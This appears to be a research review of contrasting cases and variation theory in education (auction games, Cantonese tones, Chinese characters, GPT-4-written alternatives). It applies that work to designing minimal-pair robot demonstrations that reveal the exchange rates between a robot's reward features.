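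A list of the robot's reward features would be an observer's equivalent of ready-made categories. Both results suggest that the list would help, at least when the demonstrations are complicated. However, neither study used cases with only one difference, and the list might add little when the observer sees a good minimal pair.

### Contrasting cases from a language model

A teacher cannot easily write new contrasting cases for every student's answer. Naik, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Providing tailored reflection instructions in collaborative learning using large language models*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to write them during a university course on cloud computing. Students worked in 44 small teams to design a database, which involves many trade-offs. For example, an index makes data quicker to find but takes up storage and slows down writing data.

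After each part of the task, a chatbot asked the team to reflect on its solution in light of a design principle. Some teams only reflected, while others also had to think of an alternative solution and compare it with their own. For the remaining teams, GPT-4 wrote the alternative. Its alternatives used a different strategy but kept many concrete details of the team's solution, so that the change in strategy would stand out. Of these studies, this one comes closest to producing minimal pairs automatically, although the alternatives differed in overall strategy rather than along a single dimension.

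The 120 students in the analysis learned about equally well in all three conditions. The researchers found differences only when they split the students by prior knowledge. Among students with less prior knowledge, those given GPT-4's cases had an average final score of 75 percent, compared with 63 percent for those who had to invent their own. The students who invented cases had also started lower, but the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for this. Among students with more prior knowledge, inventing a case seemed slightly better. Neither prior-knowledge group did significantly better with either kind of contrasting case than with the general request to reflect.

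In their chats, teams that got an alternative solution from GPT-4 discussed it, while teams that got the general request never brought one up. But the teams that discussed an alternative spent correspondingly less time on their own solution. The total amount of reflection predicted how much a student learned, but talking about alternatives did not. Even if a newer model wrote better cases, they might not help, because these students had already noticed the alternative and still learned no more than the others.

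## Variation theory: learning from one difference against a constant background

Most of the experiments on contrasting cases tested whether comparing examples helps. Variation theory, which the education researcher Ference Marton of the University of Gothenburg developed with his colleagues, is about which examples to compare. It predicts that minimal pairs teach people more than pairs that differ in several ways, and some of the group's experiments come close to testing this.

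### What the learner has to notice

Variation theory grew out of phenomenography, a research approach that began in the 1970s. Phenomenographers collect people's accounts of a concept and sort them into the different ways people understand it. They often use price as an example. According to *Meanings are acquired from experiencing differences against a background of sameness* (Marton and Pang, 2013), most children and many adults think a thing's price depends on its own qualities, such as its size, beauty or taste. Others think price depends on demand (how much buyers want the thing and can pay), supply (how much of it there is to sell), or both.

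An aspect is a way in which examples can vary, such as color, and it can take different values, such as green. Demand and supply are aspects of price. A critical aspect is one that the learner must notice to grasp the concept. Teachers cannot work out the critical aspects from the theory, so they have to find out what their own students are missing.

Åkerlind (2015), in *From Phenomenography to Variation Theory*, gives an example from law. Four lecturers, with up to 30 years of teaching experience, tried to say why first-year students found legal reasoning hard. Their long list of reasons included that students argued from personal opinion, forgot about the client, and wanted to look clever for the examiner. The lecturers then interviewed 21 students and found a simpler pattern. Some students thought legal rules were fixed, so that a lawyer only had to apply them in the right order. Others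 knew that a rule is open to interpretation and that a lawyer can argue for the reading that suits the client. Åkerlind considers the first understanding more incomplete than wrong, because it had not occurred to these students that the interpretation of a rule could vary.

Marton and his colleagues use the term "object of learning" for what students are supposed to learn. In *On Some Necessary Conditions of Learning*, Marton and Pang (2006) divide it into content, such as the effect of demand and supply on price, and a capability, such as making sense of a price change that students have never met. They also distinguish between what the teacher intends students to learn, what the lesson makes it possible to learn, and what students actually learn. For someone watching the delivery robot, the content would be the exchange rate between mud and steps, and the capability would be predicting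 the robot's route on a new map.

### Contrast, separation, generalization and fusion

Marton and Pang describe four patterns of variation and consider each necessary for noticing something in particular. They illustrate all four with a shortsighted child who gets a first pair of glasses. Until then, the child cannot tell poor eyesight from a blurry world.

| Pattern | What the learner must experience | The child with new glasses |
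|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A quality together with another that excludes it | Seeing clearly after seeing badly |
| Separation | One aspect varying while the others stay fixed, or vary at a different rate | Eyesight changes but the world does not |
| Generalization | One value staying fixed while other aspects vary | Glasses help in different places and at different times |
| Fusion | Two aspects varying at the same time | Eyesight gets better or worse as the glasses go on or come off |

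Contrast and separation are hard to distinguish, since putting on the glasses is an example of both. In their 2013 paper, Marton and Pang use "contrast" to cover both, meaning that the aspect to be learned varies while the others stay fixed. The rest of this report uses the word the same way. In generalization, the aspect to be learned stays fixed while the others vary. In fusion, several critical aspects vary together after the learner has noticed each of them separately.

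A minimal pair is a contrast only if its one difference is in the aspect the learner needs to notice. Two maps that differ only in the robot's color are a minimal pair, but an observer would learn nothing about mud by comparing them.

### A world where everything is green

Marton and Pang argue that nobody can acquire a new concept from several examples that share it and differ in other ways, though people often teach this way, as when a parent points to one dog after another and says "dog." If everything in the world were green, we could not notice that it was green. Likewise, a child who had never met any animals except dogs could not know what "dog" means, because nothing would distinguish dogs from animals in general. In a foreword to Lo (2012), *Variation Theory and the Improvement of Teaching and Learning*, Marton makes the same point about languages. Someone who has heard only English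 knows it just as language, and listening to a hundred more English speakers would not change that.

The argument is against induction, which here means finding what different examples have in common. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that induction is the only explanation anyone has of how people learn new concepts, and that it doesn't work, because learners can't see what the examples share unless they already have the concept. He concluded that concepts must be innate. Marton and Pang agree with him about induction but think innateness would not solve the problem, because even a child born with the concept of a dog would have to meet some other animal before "dog" and "animal" could mean different things.

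The green world example is convincing, but hardly any learner is in that position. A child who hears the word "dog" has usually seen cats, people and chairs. Marton and Pang allow for this when they discuss an experiment in which children see three triangles of different colors and textures and hear each one called a "wug." They say that children may well learn that triangles are called wugs if they have already noticed that things come in different shapes, but that otherwise they will not see what the three objects have in common. Marton and Pang could say the same about the four-year-olds who learned the word "blicket" from two hats, since those children presumably knew what a hat was and only had to learn a new name for it.

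The argument applies to aspects that the learner has never noticed varying, and it's hard to know beforehand which these are. In 2006, Marton and Pang wrote that a learner's earlier experiences can supply the variation that a lesson lacks, and that some learners will fail to notice variation even when it is present. Both points are sensible, but together they mean that no single learner's result can refute the theory. If someone learns a concept from examples that all share it, a defender can always reply that this person must have met the alternatives elsewhere. The theory can be tested on groups, because more people should notice an aspect if the lesson varies it.

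Someone watching a delivery robot already knows about mud and detours, and can probably imagine robots that avoid mud more or less than this one does. They may need less help from contrast than a child trying to learn what green is in a world where everything is green. But they may not think of the shorter, muddier route the robot could have taken.

### Classroom results and explanations after the fact

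Much of the evidence for variation theory comes from learning studies, in which a few teachers plan a lesson using the theory, one teaches it while the others watch, and the group revises it for the next class. Marton and Pang estimated in 2013 that there had been nearly 1,000 such studies, beginning in Hong Kong and spreading to Sweden and elsewhere. Students nearly always did better after the lesson than before it, and the weaker ones usually gained the most. This is weak evidence for the theory, since a lesson that several teachers have planned and revised together ought to work fairly well whatever theory they use.

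Marton and Pang's 2006 study did have a comparison group. Its 169 tenth-graders, in five Hong Kong classes, were learning how a price changes when demand and supply change together. One test question was about the 1997 bird flu outbreak, when the government killed about 1.2 million chickens but the price of live chickens fell. A good answer is that supply fell but demand fell further. Before the lessons, only one of the 169 students explained a price by the relative size of the two changes.

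Two of the teachers knew variation theory. They planned to use face masks during the SARS epidemic as the only example, and to vary demand, then supply, then both. The other three teachers, who did not know the theory, had a similar plan but used slimming treatments as the example when demand rose and bus services when it fell. After the lessons, 89.6 percent of the students in the first two teachers' classes gave the full explanation, compared with 28.3 percent in the other three classes.

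The gap is very large, but the lessons differed in more than the product. The teachers who knew the theory also showed small and large changes in demand and supply, and included cases where the two moved in opposite directions. The three classes in the comparison group followed the same plan, yet 66 percent of students succeeded in one, 11 percent in another and 6 percent in the third. Marton and Pang think the teacher of the 66 percent class did well because he drew three cases in one diagram, so that students could see them vary. This explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results. With only five teachers, some of the difference may also be due to the teachers themselves.

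Marton and Pang acknowledge that nobody can fix in advance exactly what will vary in a lesson, because a good teacher responds to the class. They discuss this under the heading "There Are No Teaching Experiments." Angelika Kullberg ran into this problem in a 2010 study they describe. She asked teachers to follow particular patterns of variation, some of which deliberately left out a variation that students needed. In some of the lessons that left it out, the students introduced it themselves.

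### Tones and syllables

Researchers can control what varies by building the pattern into the materials instead of leaving it to a teacher. Marton and Pang describe two experiments that did this with Cantonese, in which a syllable's meaning depends on which of six tones the speaker uses. People whose own language has no tones can usually hear the difference between two tones played one after the other. They have difficulty because they are used to pitch affecting the meaning of a sentence, as in a question, rather than the meaning of a word.

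In Ki and Marton's experiment of 2003, learners studied nine words made from three syllables and three tones. They heard a word and had to choose its English meaning. Everyone learned the same nine words in groups of three, but the grouping differed:

- For some learners, each group of words had one syllable and three tones. This is contrast, if the aim is to learn tones.
- For other learners, each group had one tone and three syllables. This is generalization.

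The learners who heard the tones vary were better at using tone to tell words apart. However, those who heard one tone at a time could do the whole exercise without attending to tone, because the syllable alone identified each word. Many theories of learning would predict that they would learn little about tones, so the result does little to distinguish variation theory from its rivals. It is still useful for designing demonstrations, because it shows that learners should need the relevant aspect to do the task.

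Ki, Ahlberg and Marton's 2006 experiment is more informative, because both groups had to learn tones and syllables. For one group, a computer program first varied the tone on a fixed syllable, then varied the syllable with a fixed tone, and finally varied both. For the other group, it varied both from the start. The group that began with one difference at a time did better.

Marton and Pang report which group did better in each experiment but not by how much, and both experiments were reported in conference papers, so the results are evidence of little more than the direction of the effect.

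### The auction game

A surprising classroom result led to the best-documented of these experiments. In 2005, Lo and colleagues published a study of five classes of ten-year-olds who learned about price by bidding for toys and stationery. In one class, the share of children who explained price by both demand and supply rose from 10 to 62 percent. In the other four, it rose from about 6 to about 15 percent on average. When the researchers looked for a reason, they found that only the class with the larger gain had kept the auctioned item the same while demand and supply varied.

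That explanation of one class's success was found afterward. To test it, Marton and Pang turned the auction into a computer game and randomly divided 78 fourth-graders at a Hong Kong school into two groups within each class. The children played alone, so no teacher could change the pattern. In each round they had money to bid with and saw a number of items for sale, and at the end the computer showed them the average price.

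| Round | Money per child | Items for sale | Constant-goods group | Changing-goods group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HK$400 | 9 | Boxes of candy | Snacks |
| 2 | HK$200 | 9 | Boxes of candy | Soft drinks |
| 3 | HK$200 | 7 | Boxes of candy | Balls |
| 4 | HK$400 | 6 | Boxes of candy | Decorations |

Only the money changed between rounds 1 and 2, so children could see the effect of demand. Only the number of items changed between rounds 2 and 3, which showed the effect of supply. Both changed in round 4, a pattern called fusion. The groups differed only in the goods. One group saw boxes of candy every time, while the other saw a new category in each round and different products within it, such as chips and chocolate bars. The starting prices were the same for both groups, so the children with changing goods could have ignored the labels and played the same game.

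After the fourth round, the children predicted what would happen to the price if they had much less money and there were more items for sale. The researcher then gave everyone the same five-minute summary, which stated outright that price depends on demand and supply.

Before and after the session, the children imagined that they owned the school shop and explained what they would take into account when setting the price of a hot dog or a box of biscuits. The number who mentioned both demand and supply rose from 5 to 16 of the 40 children with constant goods, but only from 5 to 6 of the 38 with changing goods. Across all five categories of answer, the groups differed statistically significantly after the session (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100). A test of only whether children mentioned both demand and supply gives roughly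 the same p-value.

This comes close to the experiment that was missing from the research on contrasting cases. Both groups could compare one round with the next, but for the first group the rounds differed in a single relevant respect, and for the second they also differed in irrelevant ways. The irrelevant differences seem to have hurt learning, even though they were only labels. They also seem to have made the summary less useful, since both groups heard the same one and only the first group learned much from it.

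The reason for the harm is less certain. The likelier explanation seems to be the one variation theorists would give, that the changing goods drew attention away from money and supply. The changing goods could also have confused the evidence, since a child who sees a lower average price in round 2 may put it down to having less money or to soft drinks being cheaper than snacks. If children had reasoned like this, more of them should have ended up believing that price depends on the product. But the number in the changing-goods group who gave that answer fell from 4 to 2, while 15 of the 38 still mentioned only demand. With numbers this small, it is hard to be sure.

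The experiment has other limits. The groups differed somewhat at the start. On the first test, 13 of the children with changing goods gave reasons unrelated to economics, compared with 6 of those with constant goods. The children took the second test straight after the session, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasted. Most of the children with constant goods still did not mention both demand and supply.

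Marton and Pang could keep the goods constant but not the price, because price depends on both aspects they were varying. When children have less money to spend and the supply stays the same, the price falls. Keeping it steady would require reducing the supply as well, and then two aspects would vary instead of one. Similarly, changing either the tone or the syllable of a Cantonese word changes its meaning. Marton and Pang argue that a result of this kind does not interfere with learning, because it varies only as a consequence of the aspects that learners are studying. Learners need to see it change to find out what those aspects do.

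A robot's route is also a result of this kind. In the minimal pair with the wall, the two maps differ only in the wall, and the robot behaves differently because of it.

### Learning from what stays the same

The auction game tested the effect of a constant background, and both groups saw demand and supply vary. *Drawing on the variation theory to enhance students' learning of Chinese characters* (Lam and Tsui, 2013) used pairs to compare contrast directly with generalization.

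Most Chinese characters have one part that hints at the meaning and another that hints at the sound. The character 溶 ("to dissolve") has the water sign on its left, where it hints at the meaning. The character 裟 ("cassock") also contains the water sign, but there it belongs to a larger part that hints at the sound, and a cassock has nothing to do with water. Second-graders often assume that any character containing the water sign is about water.

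Lam and Tsui taught the same characters to four classes in two Hong Kong schools, but paired them differently. In the contrast pairs, both characters contained the same sign, but it was a clue to the meaning of only one. For example, the water sign is a clue to the meaning of 溶 but not of 裟. In the generalization pairs, two different signs had the same position and function. The water sign in 溶 and the tree sign in 梅 (a fruit tree), for example, are both on the left and both give a clue to the meaning. In both kinds of lesson, the teacher explained the reason for each answer.

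The children then judged made-up characters, so they could not rely on ones they already knew. The test had three types of character in which the sign was not a clue to the meaning. Among the 120 children in the analysis, those who had studied contrast pairs improved on these types by 27, 27 and 37 percentage points, and those who had studied generalization pairs improved by 10, 12 and 30. The difference between the groups was significant for the first two types but not the third. Whole classes, not individual children, received each kind of lesson, so differences between the classes may have contributed to the results.

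Contrast pairs worked better, but the children who saw generalization pairs also learned something, which Lam and Tsui had not expected. Lam had already raised this problem in *On generalization and variation theory* (Lam, 2013), which appeared online in 2012. He points out that some learners eventually learn an aspect from examples in which it never varies. This is difficult to explain if people can only notice an aspect by experiencing variation in it.

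The children in the experiment may not be the best example of Lam's problem. The role of the sign stayed the same within each generalization pair but changed from one pair to the next. Over a 45-minute lesson, these children saw many signs that were clues to the meaning and many that were not, so they had the variation they needed, but not side by side. If this is right, the experiment counts less against variation theory than Lam and Tsui suppose. It would also be encouraging for paired demonstrations, because it would mean that putting the two contrasting examples next to each other made the difference.

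Marton and his colleagues do not answer Lam by name in the works discussed here, but two of their texts are relevant to his question. In his foreword to Lo's book, Marton writes that sameness is secondary, because learners first notice an aspect through contrast and then see through generalization that it applies to other examples. This explains how generalization is useful, but not how anyone could learn from it alone.

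In the paper on the auction game, Marton and Pang admit that they cannot show that people never learn new concepts through induction, since some learners apparently do. They explain this by distinguishing the variation a researcher can see from the variation a learner experiences, which may include memories of other examples. On this view, contrast makes learning more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This claim is easier to defend than the original one, but less distinctive.

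Lam's question matters for robots because a robot with fixed weights has the same exchange rate in every demonstration. If the observer has to learn the exchange rate, then any two demonstrations by the same robot, even a perfect minimal pair, are strictly an example of generalization, because the maps vary while the exchange rate stays the same. For a contrast in Marton's sense, the observer would have to see two robots with different exchange rates on the same map. None of these experiments tested anything like this, but observers may be able to imagine the second robot. For example, someone who expects the robot always to avoid mud, and then sees it drive through a patch, is comparing it with the robot they expected.

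The best pattern may also depend on what learners already know. In *The accidental resurrection of the idea of ATI (aptitude-treatment interaction)*, Pang and Marton describe an experiment with 231 tenth-graders from seven schools of different academic levels. The students learned about supply and demand from one of two sets of materials with different patterns of variation. Neither set suited everyone, and students did much better when the pattern matched what they already understood. Similarly, in the algebra experiments, beginners needed different help from students who already knew one of the methods. But this dependence on prior knowledge makes the theory harder to test, because researchers could explain almost any result by deciding afterward which pattern suited which students. To avoid this, they would need to measure what each learner knows and predict the best pattern in advance.

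### Evidence from other researchers

Controlled tests by researchers with no connection to Marton are scarce. Even Tsui, who ran the experiment on Chinese characters with Lam, had edited a book about the theory with Marton. Åkerlind writes in a review that large government-funded projects in Hong Kong and Sweden have tested the theory substantially, but such projects consist mostly of classroom studies, which have the weaknesses already described.

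Chang and Bowles (2015) provide some support, although they were not studying variation theory. They taught Mandarin tones to beginners, who learned them less well in two-syllable words than in one-syllable words. They had predicted that the tones would be harder to learn at first in two-syllable words, because the pitch of a tone varies more there. The result fits the idea that beginners do better with a constant background, although longer words may be harder for other reasons. Chang and Bowles also note that most of the evidence that varied examples help people learn speech sounds comes from experienced learners. This also fits Marton's advice to use generalization with people who have already noticed the aspect in question.

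There is also disagreement about whether variation theory is a theory of learning or of teaching. Learning Discourses' *Variation Theory*, an entry in an online catalog of ideas about education, classifies it as a theory of teaching because it adds little to our understanding of how learning works. The entry also notes that drawing attention to critical features is easier than arranging them in a sequence that leads learners to a sound understanding.

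Recent work often takes the theory as a starting point. For example, *Didactic Practices in Preservice Teachers Collaborative Work with Problem Solving* (Olteanu, 2026) uses it to analyze how trainee teachers plan and carry out lessons, but does not test whether the theory is true. A more direct comparison may come from Sweden, where Karlstad University's *Best practice?* (2026) describes plans for a graduate school that will evaluate variation theory alongside two other approaches to primary teaching, including inquiry-based learning.

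## What counts as a single difference when a robot trades off rewards

In the auction game, the researchers could halve the children's money and change nothing else in the round. They couldn't vary a robot's trade-off in quite the same way, because an observer has to see what the robot gives up to avoid mud to find out how strongly it avoids it. At least two quantities therefore have to change together. A pair of demonstrations can still isolate the exchange rate between those quantities. But demonstrations can differ in their maps, their feature counts or the weights behind them, and one difference at one of these levels often means several at another.

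### Why two feature counts have to change

Suppose the direct route on the delivery robot's map takes six steps and crosses one patch of mud. Each step lowers a route's score by 1 and each patch lowers it by 3, so the possible routes score as follows.

| Route | Steps | Patches of mud | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the mud | 6 | 1 | −9 |
| Around, with a two-step detour | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Around, with a four-step detour | 10 | 0 | −10 |

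If the detour is two steps long, the robot takes it, because −8 is better than −9. If a wall makes the detour four steps long, the robot goes through the mud, because −9 is better than −10. In each case, the two routes differ in both steps and mud, and the one with less mud has more steps.

If two routes differ in only one feature count, an observer can learn only the sign of that feature's weight. On a map without mud, the robot prefers six steps to eight, but it would do so whether the penalty per step were 1 or 100. If it prefers a clean eight-step route to a muddy eight-step route, the observer can conclude that mud is bad but not how bad. Lee and colleagues likewise conclude in a footnote that demonstrations must show at least two features relative to each other, for example by showing how many actions the robot will take to avoid mud.

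*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports a similar limit when a robot learns from a person. The robot shows the person two trajectories, the person picks the better one, and the robot revises its estimate of the weights. The robot can also name a feature it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on it. In simulations, the person then ignored every other feature. When the robot started out unsure about one feature, its performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

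They also tested the method on 12 people, who answered ten questions per task. Naming the feature improved the reward the robot learned, so concentrating on one feature is useful at first, though the participants probably also kept the other aims in mind to some extent. But one participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing them.

### The inequality behind a demonstration

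If the robot always takes the best available path, the path it takes must score at least as well as any path it rejects. Since the reward is a weighted sum, subtracting the rejected path's score from the score of the path taken gives:

weights × (counts on the path taken − counts on the path rejected) ≥ 0

Here, "×" means multiplying each weight by the difference in its feature and adding the results. Lee and colleagues use a version of this inequality to model what an observer can conclude from a demonstration.

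When the robot takes the two-step detour, its path has two more steps and one patch fewer than the foil. With the weight on steps set to −1, this gives:

(−1 × 2) + (mud weight × −1) ≥ 0, so the mud weight is at most −2

When the robot refuses the four-step detour, its path has four fewer steps and one patch more than the foil:

(−1 × −4) + (mud weight × 1) ≥ 0, so the mud weight is at least −4

The penalty for crossing a patch of mud is therefore equivalent to at least two steps and at most four. The observer gets the lower bound from a detour the robot accepts and the upper bound from a detour it refuses, so two demonstrations of accepted detours could not provide both.

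The inequality also defines exactly what it means to keep the rest fixed. The robot earns 3.5 for recharging its battery, but if both routes pass the charging station, the difference in that count is zero and recharging drops out of the calculation. The background can include other features too, as long as they contribute equally to both scores.

The two bounds can be closer together if the robot faces several patches. Suppose it must either cross *n* patches or make a detour of *d* steps around them. The penalty for each patch is equivalent to at least *d*/*n* steps if the robot goes around, and at most that many if it goes through. With three patches, the robot accepts a detour of eight steps and refuses one of ten, so the penalty for each patch is equivalent to between 2.67 and 3.33 steps.

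The relevant property of the map is therefore the length of the detour per patch of mud, which a designer can change by moving a wall or adding mud. For example, the robot crosses one patch to avoid a four-step detour, but takes the same detour to avoid two patches in a row. The earlier pair changed the wall instead of the mud, but both pairs show that the robot treats crossing a patch as equivalent to between two and four extra steps.

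### Scale and consistency

The observer does not know that the step weight is −1. Without that assumption, the two demonstrations show only that the mud weight is between two and four times the step weight. Setting the step weight to −1 is a choice of unit. Lee and colleagues instead fix the scale by requiring the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which turns −3 for mud and −1 for steps into about −0.95 and −0.32 if recharging is left out. This requirement also excludes a reward in which every weight is zero.

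In both versions, the observer has to know that each step lowers the robot's reward, since a robot rewarded for taking more steps would also go around the mud. Lee and colleagues assume that people expect a robot to be efficient.

Scale matters more if the robot sometimes makes mistakes. Many researchers, including Merker and colleagues, model noisy choices by making the probability of a route proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how consistently the chooser picks better routes. If β is 1 and the robot can choose only between the routes that score −8 and −9, it takes the better one 73 percent of the time. Doubling both weights widens the gap between the routes from 1 to 2, and the robot then takes the better one 88 percent of the time.

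The observer could see this difference over many runs but could not identify its cause, because doubling β would have exactly the same effect as doubling the weights. A robot that occasionally drives through mud it normally avoids may have weak preferences or a bad planner. The exchange rate is not ambiguous in this way, because the robot is equally likely to take either route when the detour per patch matches its rate, whatever the scale.

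### More than two features

A reward with three features has two independent exchange rates. If crossing a patch of mud is as bad as three extra steps and a recharge is worth three and a half, the robot will cross one patch to reach a charging station that is no farther away, but not two. Lee and colleagues suggest that the feature appearing in the most inequalities is often a good reference for early comparisons. Steps are an obvious candidate for the delivery robot, because nearly every alternative route changes the number of steps.

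A choice that involves all three features is harder to interpret. Suppose a two-step detour avoids a patch of mud and also passes a charging station. If the robot takes it, the observer can conclude only that the mud penalty and the value of the recharge add up to at least two steps. A robot with no mud penalty would do the same if it valued a recharge at two steps or more. So a pair isolates an exchange rate best when exactly two counts change.

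This seems to conflict with research in which people correct robots one feature at a time. Booth and colleagues describe two methods by Bajcsy and colleagues for learning from a person who pushes a robot arm. In one, the robot revises all its weights after a push. In the other, it revises only the weight of the feature that changed most, and this works better. The second method limits what the robot learns from the push, but the push still changes several feature counts. Revising one weight also changes the exchange rate between that feature and every other.

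### Three kinds of pair

A robot's behavior can be made into a minimal pair in at least three ways. A two-setting pair shows one robot on two maps that differ in one element, such as the wall. A two-reward pair shows two robots with different weights on the same map. A foil pair shows the path a robot took beside a path it could have taken. The table gives an example of each for the choice about mud.

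| Pair | What stays fixed | What changes | What the observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-setting: detour of two steps, then four | The weights and the rest of the map | The wall, and the robot's path as a result | A patch costs between two and four steps |
| Two-reward: mud at −3 and mud at −1, detour of two steps | The map | The exchange rate, and the path as a result | A patch costs one robot at least two steps and the other at most two |
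| Foil: detour of two steps, beside the route through the mud | The map and the weights | The path | A patch costs at least two steps |

All three depend on comparing a path with a foil, but they differ in how much of the comparison the observer has to imagine. In the two-reward pair, each robot's path is the foil for the other's. In the two-setting pair, the robot takes the same route through the mud on the second map that it rejected on the first. The observer therefore sees one foil but still has to imagine the four-step detour that the robot rejected.

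In a two-setting pair, the second setting adds no information if the robot behaves the same way in both. For example, if the wall lengthens the detour from four steps to six, the robot goes through the mud on both maps.

They can also mislead, because one visible change to a map may affect several counts. Suppose the wall lengthens the detour from two steps to four, but the new detour passes a charging station that the direct route misses. Going around now scores −10 + 3.5 = −6.5, which is better than −9, so the robot goes around on both maps. An observer who overlooks the charging station will wrongly conclude that a patch of mud is at least as bad as four steps.

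**Two-reward pairs.** Two robots can weight rewards differently and still behave the same way. If the detour is four steps, a robot with mud at −3 and a robot with mud at −1 both go through the mud, and an observer may conclude that they have the same priorities. The robots behave differently only if the detour per patch falls between their exchange rates, as a two-step detour does here.

When the reward has three features, a designer also cannot change only one exchange rate, because any two of the three rates determine the third. Changing the weight on mud, for example, changes both the rate between mud and steps and the rate between mud and recharging. The designer can get around this by choosing a map on which only two of the features affect the robot's choices.

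A badly chosen foil reveals little. Suppose the robot goes straight through the mud, and the foil detours to one side but still crosses the same amount of mud. The foil only adds steps, so the comparison shows only that steps are bad. Lee and colleagues criticize the standard algorithm partly because of foils like this.

The foil must also be a path the robot could have taken. If a closed gate blocks the direct route, the robot has to go around, and an observer who does not notice the gate will wrongly conclude that the robot took the detour to avoid the mud.

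Ngui and colleagues use a fourth kind of comparison, in which the robot arm's motion stays the same and a person moves the objects. If only the distance to the laptop changes, the comparison can show that being close to the laptop is bad, but not how bad. They suggest placing the laptop at the boundary of what the person finds acceptable. This could reveal how much the preference matters relative to the penalty for moving, but they leave recovering weights this way to future work.

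### Contrast or generalization

Booth and colleagues apply the terms of variation theory to robots. Contrast means showing the observer different policies in the same environment, and generalization means showing one policy in different environments. By these definitions, a pair of demonstrations with different rewards is a contrast and a pair with different settings is a generalization, as in the discussion of Lam's question.

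Booth and colleagues do not apply the definitions of contrast and generalization consistently when they classify earlier research. Two methods by Huang and colleagues both show a robot with a fixed policy in varied situations, but Booth and colleagues classify them differently. One method picks out critical states, where the choice of action matters a lot, and they call this contrast because the observer should focus on the states. The other picks environments that are informative about the robot's objective, and they call this generalization because the observer should focus on the policy.

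Whether the two-setting pair is a contrast or a generalization depends on the object of learning. If the object is the robot's policy, or the exchange rate behind it, the pair keeps that constant and is a generalization. If the object is the point at which the robot's behavior switches, the observer has to learn which detours the robot accepts. The pair then shows a two-step detour that the robot accepts and a four-step detour that it refuses, with the rest of the map unchanged. This makes it a contrast, like a dog and a cat for a child learning what "dog" means.

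For someone who works with one robot, the switching point is the more useful object of learning, because it determines what the robot will do on the next map. The two-setting pair shows the robot's behavior on both sides of that point. For someone who has to choose between two robots, or who has never considered that another robot's reward could penalize mud more or less, the two-reward pair may be better. It shows that the rate can vary between robots, which no number of demonstrations by one robot can show directly.

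The foil pair can also be a contrast if the foil would be the best path for a robot with different weights. The observer then effectively sees a two-reward pair in which the second robot is hypothetical. A path that would not be best under any reward cannot provide this contrast.

In variation theory, contrast should come before generalization, so where to start depends on how the designer defines the object of learning. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not specify how to apply it to robots, and that deciding how to group and present aspects takes a lot of experimentation. Researchers testing the theory with robots would need to choose the object of learning before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could call a successful pair a contrast and an unsuccessful one a generalization.

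### When the path does not change

A robot's path depends on the aspects being varied, like the price in the auction game or the meaning of a Cantonese word, but it responds to them less reliably. Changing a word's tone gives a different word, and a large enough change in demand will usually show up in the price. The delivery robot keeps choosing the same route until the detour per patch crosses its exchange rate, and then it switches to the other route. An observer who sees it go through the mud with detours of four, six and eight steps could reasonably but wrongly conclude that it ignores distance, or that it ignores mud. A robot demonstration therefore has to vary the right aspect against a constant background, and the variation has to cross the switching point.

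Two demonstrations in which the robot makes the same choice can still be informative. For example, the robot takes a two-step detour around one patch of mud and a four-step detour around two. Both counts have doubled, so the detour per patch is the same and so is the choice. Similarly, an equal rise in demand and supply leaves the price unchanged. An observer who has already seen mud and distance vary separately could learn from such a pair that only their ratio matters.

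### Features that move together

Sometimes two features change together on every map. Suppose all the mud in a town lies on slopes, with one patch on each slope. A robot with weights of −3 for mud and 0 for slopes would behave the same as one with −2 and −1, or one with 0 and −3. The inequality bounds the sum of the two weights, but the observer cannot tell how much of that sum comes from mud. Adding a wall does not separate the two weights, even if the designer keeps the rest of the map fixed.

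A map with a dry slope or a flat patch of mud would resolve the ambiguity. The ambiguity matters only when the robot meets such terrain, for example after moving to a flat town. The laptop and cup in Ngui and colleagues' experiment were confounded in the same way, and moving only the laptop separated their effects.

Features can also coincide by accident. In their earlier paper on teaching a robot arm, Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who pursued three of four aims and neglected the fourth. When the neglected aim was to stay close to the table, the robot performed well from the start. The movements that served the other three aims could also keep the arm low. Someone watching those demonstrations might conclude that the demonstrator cared about height.

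Merker and colleagues also discuss features that stay constant, are rare, or are hard to exercise, such as the distance to an obstacle at the edge of the workspace. If a feature varies widely across a person's demonstrations, the robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to it or failed to attend to it. This is less of a problem for someone watching a robot with a good planner, because the planner takes every feature in the reward into account. But the observer still needs maps where the feature affects the robot's behavior, since they can't learn how the reward treats mud if the robot never encounters any.

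### Rewards that are not weighted sums

The inequality assumes that every patch of mud carries the same penalty. Suppose the first patch carries a penalty of three steps and each further patch adds only one, because the wheels are already dirty. The robot would still accept a two-step detour around one patch and refuse a four-step detour, so the original pair would look the same. But three patches would carry a penalty of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 steps, and the robot would drive through them to avoid an eight-step detour. An observer who expected a weighted sum would probably predict that the robot would take the detour.

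Scaling up a map can reveal this. If the reward is a weighted sum, a robot that makes a two-step detour to avoid one patch must also make a six-step detour to avoid three. The robot with dirty wheels would go through the three patches, because its total penalty for them is 5 and the penalty for the detour is 6. A pair that changes the number of patches and the length of the detour in proportion is more useful here than a pair that changes only one of them, because it tests whether a single exchange rate exists.

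An exchange rate can also depend on context. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a kitchen robot that can pass freely over a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. The person's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same, but distance matters more when the stove is hot, and a fixed weight on distance cannot represent that change.

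Their method keeps the weighted sum but adjusts the features first. The robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that there is no difference, for example because the stove is off in both. From these answers, the robot learns an adjusted version of the feature that ignores distance when the stove is cold, and it then learns weights for the adjusted features. With simulated users, this method reached the same accuracy as the comparison methods with a tenth as many preference questions. In a study with 12 people, participants could teach the robot their own contextual preferences.

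The questions isolate one feature by naming it, which a demonstration alone cannot do. To show the effect of heat, a designer could show the robot in the same kitchen with the stove off and then on. If the robot takes the short route over the cold stove and the long route around the hot one, the observer can see that heat changes the exchange rate between distance from the stove and efficiency. This two-setting pair would therefore be a contrast even if the object of learning were the exchange rate itself.

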